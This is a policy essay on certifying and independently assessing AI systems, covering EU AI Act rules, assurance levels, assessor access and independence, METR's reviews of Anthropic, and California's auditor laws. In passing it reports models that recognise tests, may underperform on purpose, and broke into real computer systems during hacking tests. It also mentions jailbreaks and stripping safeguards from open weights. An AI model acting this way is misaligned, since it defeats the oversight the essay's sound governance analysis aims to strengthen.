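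The certificate covers other systems because changing one system can make another worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. But the same score now corresponds to a somewhat different kind of patient, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

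### Instructions and modifications under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already contains many of these ideas. It puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for emergency triage. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines expressly count systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department as high-risk and exclude tools for managing appointments. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented this draft in May 2026 with no timetable for adopting it, and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

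The Act places most duties on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the provider's instructions for use must contain. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and what might reduce it, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the necessary maintenance, the system's expected lifetime and any changes the provider planned in advance. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups of people. A separate article requires deployers to follow the instructions, much as pilots must follow the flight manual. The main omission, compared with the triage certificate, is an expiry date for the assessment.

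The Act calls a change that invalidates a system's assessment a *substantial modification*. Schnurr explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment, though EU guidance on product rules does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

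The European Commission's *Article 25* makes anyone who substantially modifies a system its provider, so a hospital that substantially modifies a triage assistant takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives makers of general-purpose products an obvious reason to say so.

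None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, such as triage or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Some triage assistants may belong to both groups, since the draft guidelines note that they can also be medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Providers of those that do must follow the assessment procedure for medical devices.

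Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers can keep selling new copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is reasonable for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it gives AI companies a reason to leave an old model in place when a safer one is available.

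### Hard cases

A general-purpose model has no single purpose for a certificate to name. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines require providers to describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. An honest description for a chatbot would cover almost anything people do with text. Schnurr points out that such systems therefore lack the assessed starting point against which the law would measure a change.

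The purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft prohibits using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee at a customer company does it anyway. The employer might then unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, which one lawyer in the article calls a potential "massive time bomb". A nurse who pastes her notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks which patient should go first would create a similar problem.

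It is best to certify the system instead of the model, because the triage assistant has a purpose and the model inside it does not. The drawback is that assessors may examine the same model hundreds of times in different products. Aviation reduces such repetition by certifying engines separately from aircraft, with limits on temperature, speed and other conditions that the aircraft's designer must respect. Model developers could similarly supply test results, but these would be much less conclusive. A change in the wording of the instructions can alter how a model behaves, so an assessor would still need to test the finished assistant.

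A silent update is harder to deal with because the hospital may not know about it. Many AI products send each request to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can replace that model while keeping its name. The hospital's contract should therefore fix the exact version and require notice of any change. But a fixed version eventually becomes riskier to use, as attackers find its weaknesses and the developer stops supporting it. California instead requires certain updates for self-driving cars that customers own or lease. If the manufacturer has released a validated update to keep the car in line with traffic law or its maps, the car may not drive itself until the update is installed.

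Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does, is a good compromise here. The certificate could allow a new model version if it passes the original test on fresh patient records, performs no worse for any major group of patients, and runs beside the old version for a month before nurses see its suggestions. The assessor would keep the test records secret so that the developer could not train on them. Even an apparent safety improvement should go through this process, because a stricter filter on drug-related requests, for instance, might stop the assistant from reading the notes of a patient who has taken an overdose.

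Advance approval works best when everyone knows what to measure. It suits retraining a scan reader on more scans of the same kind. Replacing one large language model with another is a much bigger change, and the new model may fail in ways the old tests don't cover. The EU's version also has a loophole. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, which affects who has to pay for reassessment later. Assessors should refuse to approve a class of changes unless the provider has shown that its tests can catch a bad one.

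A deployer can make a modest system dangerous by adding tools. Suppose the hospital connects the triage assistant to its bed-booking software. Previously, a nurse could overrule a wrong urgency level, but now the error can cause the software to assign the last intensive care bed to the wrong patient. If the hospital also lets the assistant read incoming email, it exposes the assistant to the hijacking attacks described earlier. Schnurr lists new tools, new data sources and revised instructions among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

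The supplemental type certificate is a good precedent. It would let the hospital make the change if it showed that the whole altered system was still safe, and the original developer would not be responsible for the hospital's change. Few hospitals could do this alone, so the EU's requirement that the original provider help them is useful. The rule fits agents less well. Schnurr notes that an agent with access to an organisation's systems may start contributing to a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for. In that case, technical limits on what the agent can access are probably more reliable than a description of its purpose.

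Open weights are the hardest of these cases. When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and alter them. An assessor can still certify one hospital's use of the model, and can check whether the hospital is running the exact version tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. But the certificate does not cover the thousands of other copies, whose owners may have removed the safeguards.

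EU law covers some of these modifiers. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses at least a third of a reference amount of computing power, generally the amount used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so the threshold is a poor measure of danger, though it may be a fair way to spare small companies from paperwork. For risks such as help with weapons, an assessor of an open model should assume that someone will remove its safeguards, and should test what the model can do without them.

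### Safety cases

A list of permitted changes cannot cover everything, so some regulators also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. California requires manufacturers to describe one when they apply to deploy automated vehicles or to extend their limits. The safety case must cover hazards from faults, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operation. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

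A safety case for the triage assistant might begin with the claim that no patient will wait dangerously longer than they would with a nurse alone. The nurse judges each patient first, and the more urgent level always applies, so the assistant can never move anyone to a less urgent level. But if it raises too many patients to a higher level, the truly urgent ones will wait behind them. In the earlier example, it wrongly flagged 80 of every 1,000 patients. A single accuracy score would not reveal these delays, so the hospital needs evidence about waiting times as well as missed emergencies. It should also check whether nurses become less careful once they have a second opinion to rely on, which the score would not show either.

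Writing and reviewing such a case for every deployment would be expensive. The expense makes sense for hospitals, power stations and agents with wide access to a company's systems, but not for a program that suggests recipes. Hospitals with similar patients and staffing could share most of a case and add only their local evidence.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, since the person writing it usually wants the system approved. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case should have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A hospital should have its safety case reviewed by someone who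 has the expertise to find flaws and no stake in whether the system is approved.

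## What makes an assessment credible: access, independence and payment

An expert reviewer with no stake in the outcome can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chooses what the reviewer sees. A reviewer with full access may soften criticism if the developer can hire someone else next time.

### What an assessor can see

An assessor with the least access can only use the product as a customer would. This shows how the finished system responds to ordinary users, but the results are hard to interpret. If the system refuses to write a computer virus, the assessor cannot tell whether the model is unable to write one or a filter stopped it.

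The developer can remove this doubt by giving the assessor special access to the model. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to be able to switch the filters off, compare several versions of the model and read its written reasoning. One useful version is a *helpful-only* model, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Testing it shows how dangerous the model could be if every safeguard failed. The written reasoning can show whether the model suspected it was being tested, as it did when Apollo Research examined GPT-5.5.

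All of this is still *black-box* access, in which the assessor sends requests and sees only the responses. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes it from two deeper kinds. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the documents about the model's development. An assessor with the weights can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, which is especially useful if the model might be underperforming on purpose.

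Even an assessor with access to the model's weights cannot learn from them how the company behaves. Records of release decisions show whether managers followed their own safety rules. Records of computing power may point to a large model that nobody mentioned, and incident files show what earlier tests missed. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures, and employees can use a confidential channel to report what their managers left out.

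Two short evaluations of Anthropic's models show how much these differences matter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few harder tasks ready. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

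In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, but a reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would probably assume the evaluation was more extensive.

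A request for access can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August noticed that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

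### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* is a grade for how much confidence an assessment justifies, given its depth and the assessor's access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. API access to several versions, with visible reasoning and control over the filters; written statements from the company and a few interviews. | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment. |
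| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, decision records, past incidents and interviews across the company. | The assessor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release rules this time. | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything and interview anyone relevant. | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties. |
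| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks that assume the company may cheat, including tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits and several separate teams. | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it. | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised chips, unknown flaws in the cryptography. |

The largest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 assessor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 assessor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases conclusions on direct evidence, and checks that the model under test is the one customers receive. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its proposers think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

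The independence requirements rise with each level too. At AAL-1, the assessor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it must be accredited, have several sources of income and apply a waiting period to staff who move between it and the developer. At AAL-3, the assessor may not depend on any single client, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they regarded AAL-1 as the best existing practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if there was investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They estimate that an AAL-1 assessment would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 roughly $1 million or more, and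 the higher levels roughly several million dollars a year.

Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could gain from this plan. METR and Apollo Research assess AI models, UL Solutions sells testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company has a certification scheme for AI agents. These affiliations are a reason to get a second opinion on the recommended minimum, but the scale is useful, mainly because it requires assessors to say what they could not have detected. It does not measure how well they did the work, so a careless team with full access could earn a higher grade than an excellent team with only API access.

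### The security risks of access

Developers have a good reason to limit access, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks that outside assessment creates:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who never obtains the weights;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards;
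- accidental exposure of confidential material;
- compromise of an assessor's passwords or other credentials;
- access that persists after the assessor should have lost it.

The study sets these risks against six types of access, from sending ordinary queries to inspecting training data and computing infrastructure, and rates how severe each risk is under each type. It drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and covers only private assessors of closed models. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the study financially or otherwise.

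The main practical lesson is to give assessors only the access they need to answer the question, for a limited time. An assessor checking whether managers followed a release rule needs their emails and meeting notes, but not the model's weights. An assessor testing whether a thief could remove the model's safety training needs to alter the weights, but can do so on the developer's machines. Hurel and colleagues divide the security measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the assessor or both.

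In other industries, companies planning a merger often let a small "clean team" read a rival's secrets on condition that its members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar teams for AI, along with monitored laptops and work on the developer's premises. Assessors should also be able to hide their tests from the developer, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

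Assessors can also cause accidents. The same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents that Anthropic described. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. Accreditors should therefore examine how an assessor runs its computers as well as how it designs tests.

Sometimes a developer will refuse access. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI assessors likewise draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification. This is a good rule because it lets the company keep its secret but prevents it from advertising a claim that assessors could not check as verified.

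### When the developer chooses and pays

Most industries that rely on outside checks let the company under examination hire the examiner. The case against doing this for AI rests on four premises:

1. An assessor needs money and access to stay in business.
2. The developer supplies both, and can choose a different assessor next time.
3. A bad report may cost the developer sales or delay a release, so it has a reason to prefer an assessor who is unlikely to write one.
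4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a lenient report from a strict one.

If all four hold, strict assessors will tend to lose work or become less strict. An assessor can become less strict without lying, for example by agreeing to a narrower scope, stopping testing a week earlier or describing a serious weakness as an "area for improvement".

An assessor's concern for its reputation is a weaker safeguard in frontier AI assessments than for something like the email assistant, where a customer can hire another team to repeat the attack. Much of the evidence in a frontier AI assessment is confidential, and the worst failures may be too rare to expose a bad assessor for years. Defenders of the arrangement usually reply that an assessor's reputation is its main asset, which would be a strong reply if the fourth premise were false, because customers would then pay more for products that a strict assessor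 had approved.

An unpaid assessor can still depend on the developer for access. METR did its September evaluation unpaid, but it needs access to the next model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has a standard called AEF-1 that forbids making payment depend on results. Brundage and colleagues support that rule but point out that an assessor may still think future work or access depends on a favourable finding. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist assessor could hardly stay below those limits because there are so few frontier developers.

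*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds further gaps in AEF-1. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An assessor could therefore leave a developer, evaluate its model and negotiate a return at a much higher salary while writing the report. The standard also allows an assessor's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps are serious because the same few hundred people move between developers, charities and assessors. However, banning everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone able to do the work.

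An assessor that has other work is less dependent on the developers it assesses. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the research group Redwood wrote that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to a random sample of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The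 experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX

Aviation has had its own failure of independence. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do some of its certification work. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit whose members review designs on the FAA's behalf while on Boeing's payroll. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

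This arrangement has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outside inspector could, and flying became much safer over the decades in which regulators relied on such delegates. But the arrangement depends on the delegates telling the regulator what it needs to know.

MCAS, the new flight-control software on the MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing made it more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly, as happened before both crashes.

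In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Information about the software had been scattered across many documents, some out of date. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, co-wrote the 2021 proposal by Falco and colleagues for audits of AI.

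A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session. Boeing's analysis classed a delay that long as potentially catastrophic, yet the company assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

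Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate, and manufacturers that interfere with delegates can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against delegates, for example through their pay.

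The FAA had far more power than any AI assessor has. It could demand documents and refuse to certify the aircraft. But it didn't know which documents to ask for, and the people who did know worked for Boeing. An AI assessor who relies on a questionnaire and an interview has much the same problem, and can't refuse approval.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The Gujarat experiment suggests two reforms. The first is pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their size, and the fund pays the assessors. Fathom describes a recent framework that includes pooled funding, licences for assessors and safeguards against shopping for a lenient one. The second is to have a neutral body choose the assessor, which is necessary because a fund alone would leave each developer free to pick one it likes.

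The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and decide which firm audits which developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would also help new auditing firms enter the market.

Neutral assignment is the best part of this plan because it deals with access as well as money. A developer that disliked a report could not ensure that it got a friendlier assessor next time. The opt-in fee is the weakest part, since the developers with the most to hide can stay out unless their customers or insurers insist that they join. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and the clearinghouse, as a federal body, could suffer from that too. It also could not assign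 audits entirely at random, as the economists did in Gujarat, because only a few teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It could draw from a short list of qualified firms instead.

Rotation limits how long an assessor can work with one client and grow comfortable with it. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step aside after five years, although the firm can stay. A new assessor would need months to learn how an AI developer works, so it would make sense to rotate individual assessors more often than the organisation they work for.

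Disclosure is easier to introduce than any of these reforms, and it is clearly needed. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them, a conflict that a list of shareholdings would not reveal. She proposes that assessors disclose such relationships before they start and submit to independent review of the quality of their work.

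Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, which is one reason to have accreditation that an overseer can withdraw. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The board can bar a firm from auditing such companies. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. The threat of losing accreditation would be credible only if there were enough assessors to replace a bad one. If only two firms could audit the leading developers, an overseer would hesitate to bar either.

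An independent audit can still be useless if it examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential risks or do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools fell under the law, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

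### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows what outside review can achieve without any of these reforms. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The argument for that rating resembles a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases it on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company also lists ways it could be wrong; for example, the models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

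METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

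The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of the models was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

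These reasons matter more than the agreement, because good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but a model that is safe because it can't do much damage becomes less safe with every improvement. The finding should therefore expire as soon as Anthropic has a substantially stronger model. The review also does not fit neatly on the AAL scale, because the reviewers read detailed internal material but ran no tests, which even AAL-1 requires.

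Anthropic had meanwhile offered METR much more. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, reports that under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

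METR's deeper access led to a more specific disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

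Readers could check less of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that they freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of what they could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that, by METR's account, had several plausible interpretations.

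SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that trust in METR is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. SE Gyges adds that METR is short of staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. By contrast, the on-site bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators have legal authority.

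The criticism about authority is correct and would apply to any assessor in METR's place. The suggestion that METR cannot criticise Anthropic fits the record less well. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned revisions in response. Such reviews are valuable expert criticism, but they are not audits, because Anthropic decided whether to invite the reviewer and could end the arrangement.

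### Secrecy, cost and delay

Developers' objections to deeper assessment deserve an answer. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding this information protects its business but may also serve the public, since publishing a faster way to automate AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. A regulator who had read both could at least check that the company had not hidden embarrassing findings by calling them trade secrets.

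The cost of an assessment is a minor problem for the largest developers, since even $1 million is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier model can cost to train. But that amount could be prohibitive for a small company, and Desai warns that expensive assurance would leave smaller developers out. As with safety cases, it makes sense to scale the assessment to the danger the system poses.

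Delay is a harder problem. An AAL-2 assessment takes months, and if every version had to wait for one, customers would sometimes have to keep using a worse model. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and security once or twice a year, examining major releases as they come out, and monitoring daily changes automatically.

Assessors who work inside the company can also start before a model is finished, so less work remains at release. But they may come to see the company's engineers as colleagues, so embedded teams need rotation more than visiting teams do.

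## Voluntary accreditation, compulsory audit and government testing in law

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. A law can make such examinations compulsory, but by December 2026 few laws did. The main arrangements differ in who must undergo an assessment and in what happens after a poor result.

| Arrangement | Who must be assessed, and by whom | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
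|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody. A developer may hire an assessor that the state has designated. | Methods that the assessor proposes | The client. The law does not require publication. | No automatic penalty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Major frontier developers, every year, by an independent auditor | State law, including a duty to follow the developer's own safety framework | The law sets rules for publication. | Audits are annual, so a new model need not wait for one. |
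| EU, biometric systems | The provider, by an outside "notified body", unless it fully applies recognised standards | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Authorities can see the file. The certificate goes into an EU database. | No certificate, so no sale in the EU |
| EU, most other listed uses | The provider assesses itself. | The same requirements | Authorities, on request | Authorities can order a repair or a withdrawal. |
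| EU, general-purpose models | Any provider that the European Commission decides to examine | The AI Act's duties for such models | The Commission | A fine, restriction or recall |
| US, CAISI agreements | Developers that have signed, by government staff | No pass mark | The developer and the government. Publication is optional. | Nothing binding |
| White House accord | Six companies, by an auditor that each one hires | Not stated | A committee of the company's board, otherwise not stated | Not stated |

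### Regulatory markets

The idea behind California's law goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves are accountable to nobody.

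Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of these firms, but can choose which. The firms compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any firm that doesn't achieve the required outcomes.

Suppose a government sets a maximum rate of serious injuries for self-driving cars. One private regulator inspects manufacturers' software, while another installs recorders and studies how the cars drive. The government can count the injuries involving cars made by each regulator's clients, so it does not need to know which method is better.

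Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing lenient regulators' licences, which works only if the government can tell a lenient regulator from a strict one. It probably can for self-driving cars, which drive enough miles for injury rates to differ visibly. But if one regulator's clients have a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a one in 10,000 chance, both regulators will most likely have a perfect record for decades, and companies would choose the cheaper one.

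A regulatory market is therefore much better suited to something like the triage assistant than to the worst risks from frontier models. For those risks, the government would have to measure something it can observe more often than catastrophes, such as how long experts need to break a model's safeguards.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), AI auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose the designation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity among the grounds for suspending or removing an IVO.

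SB 813 keeps one important part of the regulatory market by having each applicant propose its own tests and methods. It leaves out the other two, a state target for how safe an AI system should be and a requirement that companies hire an IVO. SB 813 expressly states that developers and deployers need not undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

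Earlier drafts were closer to what Clark and Hadfield proposed. In one version included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons acceptably low. It would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificates of those that fell short, and certification would have given developers some protection in court. A California Assembly analysis describes a later draft with a state commission and two sets of standards, one for meeting state law and a tougher one for companies that went well beyond it. None of these provisions survived, so California will recognise competent assessors, which is effectively accreditation, but will not define what counts as a safe system.

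Under SB 813, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but the bill does not require it to publish what it found at a particular developer. If it redacts part of its annual report, for example to protect a trade secret, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must include their registration number in their advertisements and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer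 the case to the attorney general.

The register does not cover all testing. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a team hired to jailbreak a chatbot would not have to register. Registration also does not show that an auditor is competent. The digest describes fees, disclosures and rules of conduct, whereas SB 813 deals with expertise. A company that advertises an audit by a "registered" auditor may be relying on customers to mistake registration for competence.

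The legislature also relaxed AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. A draft would have barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months before or after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

Both laws will take a long time to have any effect. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the agency then has another year to write its criteria. An IVO designated in early 2028 would owe its first report in 2029 at the earliest. Running a register also costs money. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The Business Software Alliance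 (2025), an industry group, opposed that version.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme

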